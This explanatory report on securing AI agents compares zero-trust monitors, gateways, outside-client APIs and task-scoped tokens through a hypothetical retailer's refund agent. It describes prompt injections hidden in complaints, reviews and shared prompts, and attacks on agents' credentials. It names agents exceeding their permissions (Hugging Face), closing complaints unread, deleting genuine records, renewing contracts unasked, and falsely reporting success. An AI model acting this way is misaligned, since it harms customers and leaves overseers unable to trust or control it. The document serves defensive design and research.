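*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) applies zero trust to agents on supercomputers, where many research groups share storage and machines. Its main concern is what it calls the hijacked authorized agent, which holds a scientist's valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Checking identity and context is "necessary but insufficient" because such an agent passes those checks.

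The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile of what its task should involve: the files it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, its time and memory limits, and where data may flow. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and reports every second to a central program, which compares the report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

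Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, reverse the arrangement by using AI agents as the policy engine. Their system does not protect against agents so much as trust them with the decisions. One agent coordinates eight specialists in subjects such as identity, certificates and threats. A refusal from any of three core specialists is final. Otherwise the system averages the trust scores s from all the specialists it consulted, weighting each by that specialist's stated confidence c:

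T = Σcs / Σc

It allows the request if T reaches the threshold for the part of the network that holds the resource, such as 0.85 for a classified part. The researchers tested the system on a simulated battlefield network.

The table compares these two systems with the gateway from *aiAuthZ*. Researchers built and tested all three.

| System | What makes the decision | Results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
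| AEGIS, from Li and colleagues | Fixed rules from a profile of the task | Caught all 4 types of attack; no false alarms in 42 harmless actions | About 0.5 seconds to detect an attack |
| aiAuthZ, from Kodathala | Fixed rules about callers and tool calls | Stopped all 8 test attacks for each of 15 models | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision |
| Agentic-ZTA, from Roy and colleagues | AI agents | 95 percent correct on 160 invented requests | 46 to 134 seconds per decision |

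AEGIS contains an attack only after detecting it, so some data gets out first. In the tests, 50 to 519 bytes left before detection. That is very little scientific data, but a name and postal address take up perhaps 80 bytes, so 519 bytes could hold about six customers' details. Reporting every tenth of a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds but used more processing. For the refund agent, a gateway that checks each reply before sending it would be safer.

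The perfect detection score should also be treated with some caution, because every attack in the tests broke a rule in the profile or matched a known pattern. The tests don't show what happens when an attacker stays within the rules. Li and colleagues accept that the system is only as good as the profile, and recommend that people review profiles when the stakes are high. When they reduced the profile to a simple list of file paths, AEGIS caught none of the attacks. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but if those actions were independent, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent.

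The aiAuthZ tests show how much protection a gateway can add to a model's judgment. Without the gateway, the models that completed the evaluation refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. In a separate test on banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, while a defense that marks untrusted text for the model let two injections succeed. The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment, to a first-time recipient. This is a small practical example of the indistinguishable pair, because a rule that checks only whether a recipient is known cannot distinguish a new supplier from an attacker's account.

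Much of aiAuthZ's strength comes from tying each tool call to a recent message signed by a verified user. An injected line that claims to come from the owner gains no authority, because it lacks the owner's signature. But Kodathala states that the signature requirement does not constrain an injection that acts under the current user's own authority. The refund agent starts work when a customer's e-mail arrives, so no employee is there to sign the request. The retailer's mail system could sign each message automatically, but it would also sign an attacker's messages.

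Agentic-ZTA does worse than a simple program that Roy and colleagues built for comparison, which applied the same policies as fixed if-then rules. That program decided all 160 requests correctly and took less than a millisecond. Agentic-ZTA's AI agents allowed 3 of the 80 requests they should have refused and refused 5 of the 80 they should have allowed. The comparison favors fixed rules because each invented request listed plain facts, such as a valid certificate or a failed login check. Roy and colleagues argue that AI agents could adapt to new threats and explain their decisions, but the 160 requests did not test adaptation.

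The delay alone would rule the design out for the retailer. If the refund agent made four tool calls for each of its 200 daily e-mails, and the system checked the calls one at a time at 134 seconds each, a day's checks would take about 30 hours. At the error rate in the test, the system would also refuse about 50 of 800 legitimate calls. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but the specialists would probably still share many weaknesses, because they all ran on one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1.

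Other work is still at the proposal stage. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood et al., 2025) presents a blueprint that combines verifiable agent identities with permissions that adjust to an agent's trust level. The blueprint is meant to counter malicious commands that lie dormant in an agent's memory until an event triggers them. The paper supports it with a mathematical analysis, but the guarantees hold only as far as the paper's model of attackers matches real ones. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project that would apply the zero-trust guidelines to agents inside companies and track where prompts and data come from. Their concept paper leaves open how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

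### The three failures under zero trust

Zero trust is strongest against stolen credentials. A thief who copies the refund agent's token and tries it on another machine will probably fail, because the machine is wrong or the token has expired. Zero trust doesn't fully prevent manipulation, misalignment or overreach, because in all three the legitimate agent uses its own access.

Zero-trust architecture limits the damage a manipulated agent can do. The agent can't open personnel files or contact an unknown server. A token limited to one complaint would prevent it from leaking other customers' addresses, but the fraudulent $150 refund would still go through.

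Zero trust does not stop most misaligned behavior. The agent that closes complaints unread has permission to close complaints and was assigned to do so. No outsider gave it instructions, so checking where its instructions came from reveals nothing wrong. Zero trust helps when a misaligned agent needs something beyond its permissions, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Each system that checks the agent's requests is another chance to stop it.

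Overreach passes these checks for a similar reason. When an employee tells the agent to remove duplicates, the task is real and the employee is entitled to give the instruction, so both added inputs support every deletion. Only a rule about earlier actions, such as a cap on deletions, would limit the damage, and the agent might still delete the second complaint about the lamp before reaching the cap.

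## Treating the agent as an outside client

A cap on deletions works whether the refund agent has made a mistake, has been tricked or is pursuing a goal of its own. Companies already rely on limits like this when they open their systems to outsiders. An airline that lets travel websites book seats through its API decides what any caller may do and refuses everything else, without vetting the websites' programmers. The retailer could treat its own agent the same way, as an outside client whose every request might be hostile.

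### How engineers harden a public API

A public API receives requests from programs that its owner did not write and cannot inspect. An attacker can bypass the website and send the API any request, so the owner's server has to check each one.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, keeps a list of the ten most serious API security risks. According to Auth0, a company that sells login software, broken object-level authorization topped both the 2019 and 2023 editions. An API with this flaw checks who is calling but not whether the caller may access the requested record. In an example from *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, an attacker requests a shop's financial information from an address containing "shop1", changes it to "shop2" and receives another shop's figures. OWASP (2023) advises developers to consider checking the caller's access in every function that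 looks up data using an ID from the user. Ignoring the ID in the request and using the one the server stored when the caller logged in is safer still.

The table applies the whole list to the retailer.

| Failure on the OWASP list | What could happen to the retailer | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Broken object-level authorization | A customer changes an order number and reads a stranger's order | Check the caller's right to each record |
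| Broken authentication | A thief gets in with a forged token | Use well-tested login software |
| Broken object property-level authorization | An order lookup also returns the staff's notes on suspected fraud | Return only the fields the caller needs |
| Unrestricted resource consumption | One caller requests a million orders | Limit request rates and the size of results |
| Broken function-level authorization | A customer calls the operation that approves refunds | Check the caller's right to each operation |
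| Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | A program buys every discounted lamp within a minute | Limit amounts per customer and watch for automated use |
| Server-side request forgery | A link to a "photo" makes the server fetch a private internal page | Accept links only to approved places |
| Security misconfiguration | An error message reveals details of the database | Apply and review secure settings |
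| Improper inventory management | An old version of the API still runs without the newer checks | List every version and retire old ones |
| Unsafe consumption of APIs | The retailer's software trusts harmful data from a courier | Check partners' data as strictly as customers' |

Engineers also keep the number of operations small so that there is less to misuse, and they validate the inputs to each one. A refund request, for example, should contain a positive amount no larger than the price the customer paid.

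### The on-behalf-of design

The software developer Ayende Rahien argues in *AI Agents Security* that models are not trustworthy enough to be part of a company's internal systems, and that the company should treat an agent as an untrusted outsider "even if it is something that you built". Rahien compares this to a prison that lets a defense attorney meet an inmate. The prison cooperates with the attorney without expecting the attorney to be on its side.

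Under this design, the agent acts for one user and has the same access as that user. In an online shop, it can read the current customer's invoices and search the product catalog. It can read this data in bulk, which would be awkward through a web page, so it is still useful for tasks such as finding every invoice from a certain period. To change anything, it must use the shop's API, which applies the usual business rules and records the action. If a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol, the operation that adds items to the cart should reject the item, whatever the model outputs.

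If a customer persuades the agent to ask for another customer's orders, Rahien wants the request to fail, just as changing the customer number in a web address fails in a well-built shop. The agent never holds the shop's wider authority, so a customer can't turn it into a confused deputy.

### The refund agent on the customer's side

Anyone can e-mail the complaints mailbox without logging in, so for this design the retailer would have to move complaints to a page that requires a login. When Ben reports his broken lamp there, the server starts a new copy of the agent with a token for Ben's session. The agent can list Ben's orders, read his complaint, request a refund and write a reply that appears on Ben's page. None of these operations accepts a customer number, because the token already identifies the session as Ben's.

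A hidden line asking for other customers' addresses now achieves nothing, because no operation returns them.

Refunds need a bigger change. A customer can request a refund but can't approve one, so an agent with no more access than the customer can't approve one either. Instead of judging each claim for the retailer, as the original agent did, the new agent can only collect the facts and submit a request for an employee or a fixed rule to decide. Rahien's design suits an agent that serves its user, but not one that has to make a decision about that user. If the retailer lets the agent approve refunds anyway, the fraudulent $150 refund becomes possible again.

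The design contains misalignment less well than it first appears. If customers can withdraw their complaints, a misaligned agent can withdraw Ben's to shorten the queue. It can't withdraw anyone else's complaint from Ben's session, but copies of the same model may do the same in every other session. The retailer could prevent this by making customers press the button themselves. The design also reduces overreach but doesn't eliminate it. The customer with the two broken lamps sent both messages, so an agent in that customer's session could still mistake the second for a duplicate and withdraw it.

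The agent can also misuse the current customer's other permissions, such as canceling orders or spending money on a saved card. Rahien maintains that an agent can cause no damage "that the user cannot also cause on their own". Commenters on the article pointed out that an agent may do things the user could do but never would. In one commenter's example, an attacker shares a helpful-looking prompt with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards and send them to the attacker. Another warned that product reviews could also contain injections. If a customer asked for drills with no complaints about overheating, the agent would read text written by strangers while able to make purchases on the customer's behalf.

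Rahien replied by separating risks to the user from risks to the system. A caller who poses as a grandson and persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards harms her, but not the bank. If the same caller could deceive a bank teller, many more people would be at risk. The distinction correctly describes how far the damage can spread, but it is less reassuring to the customer, who did not choose the agent or decide to show it strangers' reviews. One reader expected legal liability to follow. Rahien also suggests dividing the work between agents. For the drills, one agent could filter the reviews and pass a list of products to another agent that can buy. The retailer should make sure that the list contains only product numbers, since a written summary could include the injection.

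### An agent whose job spans many customers

The manager's monthly summary is a harder case, because the manager is allowed to read every complaint, so the agent is too. Ordinary APIs have the same problem. Auth0 points out that comparing the caller's ID with the ID on the record works for customers but fails for an administrator who is allowed to see every user. One of Rahien's readers raised the same concern about agents acting for bank representatives and HR departments.

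The retailer can sometimes split such a job by customer. It could start a separate run of the agent for each complaint, with access only to that customer's records, and have each run return a product number and one reason from a fixed list. An ordinary program would then count the answers. A hidden line in one complaint could make that run report "wrong color" instead of "arrived broken", but it could not reach the other complaints. The manager would learn less, however, because complaints about an unlisted problem, such as an annoying hum in a new lamp, would probably end up under "other".

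Splitting does not work when the task requires comparing accounts, such as finding five that claim refunds from one address. In that case, the API can withhold some of the data. Wallarm, an API security company, stresses that a caller entitled to some properties of a record may not be entitled to all of them. The agent needs to know which addresses match but not what they are, so the API can replace each address with a code that is the same every time the address appears. The retailer should also give this agent no way to send e-mail, in case the complaints themselves contain names and addresses.

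### A browser agent in a logged-in session

A browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types, often in a browser where its user has already logged in. It automatically meets Rahien's condition of having no more access than the user, but it may have all of the user's access, to a bank, a mailbox and an employer's systems at once. A website's defenses limit what each account can do on that site, but they don't stop a comment on one site from steering the agent on another.

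Christodorescu and colleagues show how much narrower the access could be. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, so it needs no access to the rest of GitLab or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different rights, and by then it may have read an attacker's text. Clearing its memory before working out the new rights is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned.

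Rules about clicks are hard to write, because a click on the same part of the screen can post a comment on one page and delete a project on another. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, instead checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. These requests identify the action more clearly, so a rule can allow a comment on issue 7745 and block all other actions. The system relies on the website's developers to explain what the requests mean. Researchers also still need a dependable way to turn a task in ordinary language into the right rules.

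Fisher and Galluzzo write in NIST's *Back to the Future* that companies may struggle to tell a consumer's agent from a human, especially if the consumer has shared a password with the agent. The FIDO standards group is looking at agent credentials tied to the user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

Some standard API defenses also assume that automated callers are unwelcome. *API 06:2023 — Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* recommends looking for transactions too quick for a person and adding CAPTCHAs, puzzles designed to keep programs out. These defenses would also block an honest customer's agent. The retailer would do better to offer agents a separate API, with limits on rates and amounts, so that they have no reason to pose as people.

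None of this protects the retailer from a browser agent that a clerk uses in the staff system. The clerk is allowed to open every customer's record, so the agent can too.

### An agent that a vendor runs

Many companies buy agents that run on a vendor's servers and hold keys to the buyer's internal systems. In *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat*, the security company Palo Alto Networks describes such an agent as an external supplier with an insider's privileges. In August 2025, thieves used such keys to steal data from companies using Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft.

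Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. They also connected it to other systems, including Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections. According to a summary in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and took customers' tokens. When Salesloft published these findings in September, CyberScoop reported that the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

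In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the thief used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. The thief also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The theft did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's own software. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

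One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On August 12 the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of records there. Over the next few days the thief studied how Cloudflare handled support cases and looked up how many requests the API would accept. On August 17 the thief exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Some customers had pasted secrets into their support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access on August 20, but Cloudflare did not hear about the theft until August 23.

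Drift was already an outside client in that it reached Salesforce through an API, but this did not protect Cloudflare because Drift's credential could read far more than a conversation with a website visitor required. A narrower interface might have let the chatbot create a support case and read the current visitor's own cases, with no bulk export. A limit on volume would also have helped. At 100 cases an hour, the thief could have copied at most 10,900 cases in the 109 hours between the first login and the end of the export, and only by staying active throughout.

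The identity company Okta used Drift too, and the thief tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Many companies skip this measure, which CyberScoop describes as manual, often laborious to set up, and dependent on support from every vendor involved. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless on another machine. Either measure can stop a thief who uses a stolen token elsewhere, but not harmful requests from Drift's own servers, where they would originate if somebody manipulated the agent itself.

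The published accounts do not describe anyone tricking Drift's model, or the model taking data on its own. Stealing the same token from a simple contact form would have given the thief the same records. The theft shows how much harm can follow when a vendor stores powerful tokens for hundreds of customers in one place, but it is not evidence of how often agents misuse their access. Companies that buy agents will create more such stores. Okta reports that in October 2025 attackers began using tokens stolen from another vendor, Gainsight, in the same way.

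A 2026 case involved a product whose agents did act inside users' applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says that an intruder in the company's cloud environment probably stole some users' OAuth tokens. At least one employee of the web-hosting company Vercel had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

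Here too, a thief, not the agents, misused the access. But Vercel itself had never become a customer of Context AI, and an employee could still connect an outside agent to its systems with a click. Context AI says Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad permissions. The retailer can write a careful API for its refund agent and still be exposed in this way if it doesn't control which outside agents its staff may connect.

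### Limits that hold whatever the agent intends

The best argument for the outside-client model is that the retailer does not have to work out the agent's goals. Whatever the agent reads and whatever goal it pursues, it can affect the retailer's systems only through requests that the API accepts in Ben's session, as long as it has no other way in and the API's checks work. An insider-threat program has to detect bad behavior before it can respond, whereas the API's limits apply from the first bad request.

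The limits are also easier to test than a model. The retailer's engineers can log in as Ben, request another customer's order and confirm that the API rejects the request. The result does not depend on the wording of an e-mail, and it still holds when the supplier updates the model. The API also does not have to distinguish Ben's own odd request from one an attacker planted, because neither can reach beyond Ben's account.

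This approach depends on the API's checks working, which is hard to ensure. Broken object-level authorization remains common, and an agent can try far more requests than a curious customer would. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited rights may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential while pursuing a goal. OpenAI's agents did both at Hugging Face. This is a reason to test the API against a client that is actually hostile, even if the retailer has no particular reason to distrust its agent.

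### Needs nobody foresaw and calls that add up

The main argument against the model is that somebody has to foresee every legitimate need. In Rahien's shop, the agent can see whether a product is in stock but not how many are left, so it can't tell a hotel manager whether the shop has thirty lamps. The retailer could add an operation for this, but the next customer may want a replacement shade instead of a refund, or delivery to two addresses. Companies use agents partly because they can handle requests nobody planned for. Under this model, the agent has to pass such requests to an employee or leave them undone.

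The retailer will be tempted to keep adding operations until the interface allows as much as a staff account does. A general operation that runs any database query, for example, would restore the agent's flexibility but remove most of the protection.

Permitted calls can also do harm in combination. A10 Networks, a network security company, explains that abuse of sensitive business flows differs from the other risks on the OWASP list because the function works as intended and the damage comes from automating it at scale. Suppose the retailer's API automatically pays any refund request of up to $200 that matches an order. With 200 complaints a day, a flaw shared by every copy of the agent could cost the retailer up to $40,000 a day, even if every payment is within the limit.

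A total cap of $5,000 a day would limit daily losses to that amount whatever the agents did. But after a faulty batch of lamps, 25 honest customers with $200 claims would use it up, and the next customer would have to wait for an employee to raise the cap. No technical standard can specify the right amount, because it depends on the retailer's sales and how much fraud the retailer can afford.

Information can add up in the same way. If the cart rejects any quantity larger than the stock, an agent can find the hidden stock figure by requesting one lamp, then two, then three, until the API rejects the request. A customer could do this by hand, though few would bother. An agent trying to help the hotel manager might do it in seconds.

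## The case for and against a separate category

Security engineers designed the insider model for employees, the zero-trust model for networked computers, and the outside-client model for strangers' programs. Many people who work on agents think none of the three fits and agents belong in their own category. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents to CAISI commonly distinguished agents from both ordinary software and chatbots because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and long chains of actions at machine speed. But the most common request in the same replies was to extend existing frameworks.

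Those positions conflict less than they seem to, because calling agents a new category can mean that they need a new type of identity, should hold a new form of authority, fail in a new way, or need new controls. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

### A new type of identity

NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo want organizations to treat agents as "first-class entities". Each agent would have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Their main reason is accountability. Many people run an agent on their own computer under their own account, because that is the quickest way to start. The agent then acts in that person's name with all of their access, so a bank may later be unable to prove who ordered a transfer.

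OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security executives, also separates agents from staff. OpenAI warns companies not to treat an agent's identity as a workforce identity, even when the agent acts for an employee. It builds the agent's identity from a bill of materials listing the software behind the agent, a runtime identity naming the running program, and other identifiers for the task and the session.

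The Australian Signals Directorate gives similar advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The six agencies ask developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys. They also want a registry of approved agents, with access denied to any agent or key not listed in it.

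All of this separates agents from people, but it doesn't require a new type of identity, because the workload identity systems that already identify running programs can identify agents too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. In a commentary on the first version, TapPass summarized its premise as "an AI agent is a workload". The draft's six authors include employees of Okta and OpenAI, so it probably doesn't differ much from OpenAI's guide.

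Workload identity doesn't show which instructions an agent is following, which is the gap the OpenID Foundation described. Nguyen and Husain (2026) try to close it in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. They argue that agents must be independent security principals, alongside users, devices and services. In their design, an agent's identity token can list its approved model and tools and include a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its standing instructions. The organization receiving a request compares these details with a signed report of what the agent is running.

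Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulated group of organizations, with five models and up to 75 attempts at each attack. The table shows how often each attack failed. Some attacks failed even without the checks because the models refused.

| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| A caller with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
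| Someone rewrites the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| A caller repeats an old transaction | 15% | 75% |
| One organization's agent tells another's to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The checks stopped every attempt by an attacker who lacked credentials or had altered the agent. They made no difference to prompt injection, which leaves the agent's keys, model and standing instructions unchanged. The gains on repeated transactions and changes to another organization's records came from rules about individual tool calls, so a better identity would not have produced them. The models, including GPT-4o-mini, were small and old, and newer ones would probably refuse more of the attacks. That would change the first column more than it would change what an identity check can detect.

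NIST has not settled what an agent's identity should contain. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether the identity details should stay fixed or change with each task. NCCoE still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the center now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). The proposed project would start with agents inside companies and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so at first it would not help a shop recognize a customer's agent.

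Another reason to reuse existing standards is commercial. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that every other firm will have to build for whichever identity design NIST chooses, which gives its inventor a lasting advantage. Even a voluntary standard can have this effect once courts, insurers and government buyers treat it as the measure of reasonable care.

### A new form of authority

An identity establishes who is acting, but a company also has to decide what this agent may do today. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

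An employee assigned to pay approved invoices would probably recognize a subscription renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and go ahead. OpenAI's answer is task-scoped authority, permission that covers one assigned task and ends with it. The agent could pay approved invoices under that permission, but renewing a subscription would need a separate decision.

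Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay this week's approved invoices. In OpenAI's design, the credentials would work roughly like this:

1. The employee signs in and starts the task. The agent's running program proves its own identity separately.
2. An authorization service issues a task token. It names the employee and the agent, and states the purpose and limits of the task.
3. When the agent wants to pay an invoice, its harness exchanges the task token for a narrower one that lasts a short time and works only for that action at the payment service. If the action is outside the task, the authorization service refuses and the agent never gets a credential for it.
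4. The payment service checks who is acting, for whom and within what limits, and applies its own rules on amounts.
5. The temporary authority expires when the task ends. The log connects the employee, the agent, the task and the payment.

Put formally, let U be the set of actions the employee may take, A the set the agent may ever take, and T the set that the task covers. The payment service should accept only actions in

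U ∩ A ∩ T

An exchange can make this set smaller but never larger. The renewal isn't in T, though it may well be in U and A, since the employee may be allowed to renew subscriptions and the agent can make payments.

The payment service can enforce T only through facts it can check. If it receives only an approved vendor and a permitted amount, it can't distinguish a subscription renewal from an invoice. The token could require a purchase order number, so that the agent can pay only for something the company has already agreed to buy, but somebody has to think of that requirement before the agent finds the expiring subscription.

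Companies can build most of this with finished standards. The unfinished standards mainly cover what happens after the first service receives a token and calls other services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that preserves the details of the original request through the whole chain of calls. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field that names the agent, alongside the existing field for the principal. Both are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF, an internet standards body, describes as working documents (IETF, 2026).

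| Standard | Role in the sequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited rights | Finished |
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Exchanges one token for another | Finished |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permitted action in detail | Finished |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | Ties a token to a key that its holder must have | Finished |
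| SPIFFE | Identifies the agent's running program | Published and in use |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the request's details from service to service | Draft with working-group agreement, due to go for final review this month |
| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Names the agent in those details | One author's draft, with an expiry date of November 23, 2026 |
| Guidance from Kasselman and colleagues | Explains how to combine existing standards for agents | Draft that an IETF working group has adopted under a new name |

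None of the finished standards includes a common list of tasks. Rich Authorization Requests gives companies a format for detailed permissions, but each service has to define what its permissions mean.

This may not be a new form of authority. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege already tied access to the needs of a task, and Hardy's capabilities attached a right to each request. Companies also limit people this way. A clerk who may pay invoices, for example, usually may not sign contracts. Agents differ in how much of the limit a company has to write down. A clerk understands much of it without a written rule, and a conventional program can do only what its code specifies. The company can't rely on either with an agent, so it has to state the limit for each task in a form that a machine can check.

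### A new class of failure

In its reply to CAISI, Anthropic argued that agents can fail in a way that US incident definitions do not describe. Its main example is the definition in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which NIST uses in its guide to incident response. All seven example incidents in that guide begin with "an attacker". Anthropic quotes the part of the definition about events that jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". The agent that deduced salaries from budgets and offer letters used only documents it was allowed to read, so it arguably had authority, and in the technical sense it breached no confidentiality.

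Anthropic found the same gap in several other NIST documents, which deal with outside attackers or people who misuse a system on purpose. An early draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI named badly specified goals and misalignment as a risk, but the final version dropped the passage. Microsoft also told CAISI that the incident definitions don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

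This argument omits half of the statute's definition, under which an event also counts as an incident if it violates the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. A company that forbids its agents to infer salaries could therefore treat the inference as an incident, even if the agent had permission to read the data it used. But this helps only with harm that a law or policy forbids, and few companies have a policy against an agent misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong e-mails.

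Insider definitions fit these cases better because CISA's and the US task force's already include unintended harm. Human insiders can cause the same kind of harm, as when a clerk misreads instructions or a curious analyst works out a colleague's salary from files on a shared drive.

A company could still mishandle such a case. If it classifies the deletion of the e-mails as an insider threat, the report may go to people who usually respond by interviewing someone. The incident responders, who could stop the agent and restore the e-mails, may be looking for an attacker. Anthropic's point is therefore more convincing as a criticism of procedures than as evidence of a new kind of harm.

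Anthropic's claim that nothing malfunctioned in these failures is also open to dispute. A customer whose ordinary e-mail program deleted the wrong messages would call the program defective. Whether a failure counts as a malfunction could affect who pays for the damage. OpenAI, which sells agents as Anthropic does, says in its guide that whoever deployed the agent is responsible for the outcome.

Anthropic asks only for shared terms, so that developers and their customers can describe cases precisely enough to compare them. It accepts that no definition can settle in advance whether an action is a failure, because that depends on what the user meant and what happened next. Shared terms would still be useful, since nobody can count cases of overreach without agreeing on what to count. NIST had already taken a step in this direction two months earlier, when its CAISI request listed uncompromised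 models as a source of risk. The newer definition of a control incident from NIST, the NSA and CISA goes further, although it leaves out manipulation.

### A need for new controls

Fisher and Galluzzo doubt that securing agents requires starting over. They write that many of the problems they discuss are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", such as shared passwords, tokens that stay valid for too long, and accounts with more access than the work requires. A company that had already solved these problems for its staff and software would have done much of the work needed to secure agents. One reader of their post disagreed, replying that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

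Riggs and colleagues summarized the replies to CAISI in NIST AI 800-5 and found support for both sides. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about them are holding back adoption. They also agreed that the old security principles remain relevant but need adapting. These findings are compatible with Fisher and Galluzzo's view, because the decades-old problems mostly concern credentials, while the principles need adapting to deal with how an agent behaves once it has credentials.

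The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a similar middle position. They advise organizations to handle agent security within existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because agents run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the usual attacks. They also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

Much of the agencies' detailed advice, such as using short-lived credentials, separating networks and keeping a list of approved components, would suit any important server. But some of it makes sense only for a system that interprets text and pursues goals. The agencies want developers to describe tools in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They also want operators to compare an agent's current objective with the approved one, and its actions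 with its stated intentions.

These newer controls are the least proven. The agencies describe the evaluation methods as still evolving and the relevant standards as immature. A model can also state an acceptable objective while pursuing another, as Gemini did when it reported a successful training run. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, CAISI's respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and oversight of the agent while it runs, and the first two are decades old. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and two security companies also called for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, a kind of checkpoint that engineers have called a reference monitor since the 1970s.

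The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organizations consider dropping a repetitive process instead of automating it. The refund agent reads home addresses and pays out money, so a cautious retailer following this advice would probably let it draft replies and little else. Many organizations have already gone further. The agencies open the same guidance by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defense and critical infrastructure.

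### The combined proposal and the refund agent

Suppose the retailer adopts all of this. Each copy of the refund agent has its own identity and gets a new token for each complaint. The order database and payment service check that token, and the retailer's definition of an incident includes harm caused by an authorized agent.

When a complaint arrives, the mail system opens a task and the authorization service issues a token that names the complaints department and the copy of the agent. The token can't name the customer as the principal, because customers have no right to approve refunds and U ∩ A ∩ T would then contain none. If the complaint contains a hidden request for other customers' addresses, the harness can't exchange the token for one that gives access to their orders. This limit on the agent's authority prevents the leak, which an identity check could not do because the agent's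 identity is the same before and after it reads the request. The unjustified $150 refund still goes through, because paying refunds is part of the task.

The separate tasks also let the retailer cancel the one that went wrong while the other copies keep working. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid elsewhere, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way, so the retailer has to do both.

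Misalignment is harder to contain, because closing a complaint is also part of the task. The retailer could make the queue reject any closure that doesn't follow a refund or a reply, but an agent trying to shorten the queue could send every customer a meaningless one-sentence reply. Comparing the agent's stated objective with the approved one would probably reveal nothing, since both would be to resolve complaints. The broader definition of an incident helps a little, because a supervisor who finds complaints that the agent closed unread would have a reason to report them and look for more.

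In the overreach case, the agent receives a token for deleting queue entries because the employee told it to remove duplicates, and it uses the token to delete genuine complaints. The agencies recommend human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when deleting critical records. Approval could keep the second complaint about the lamp from being deleted if the reviewer read both messages, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

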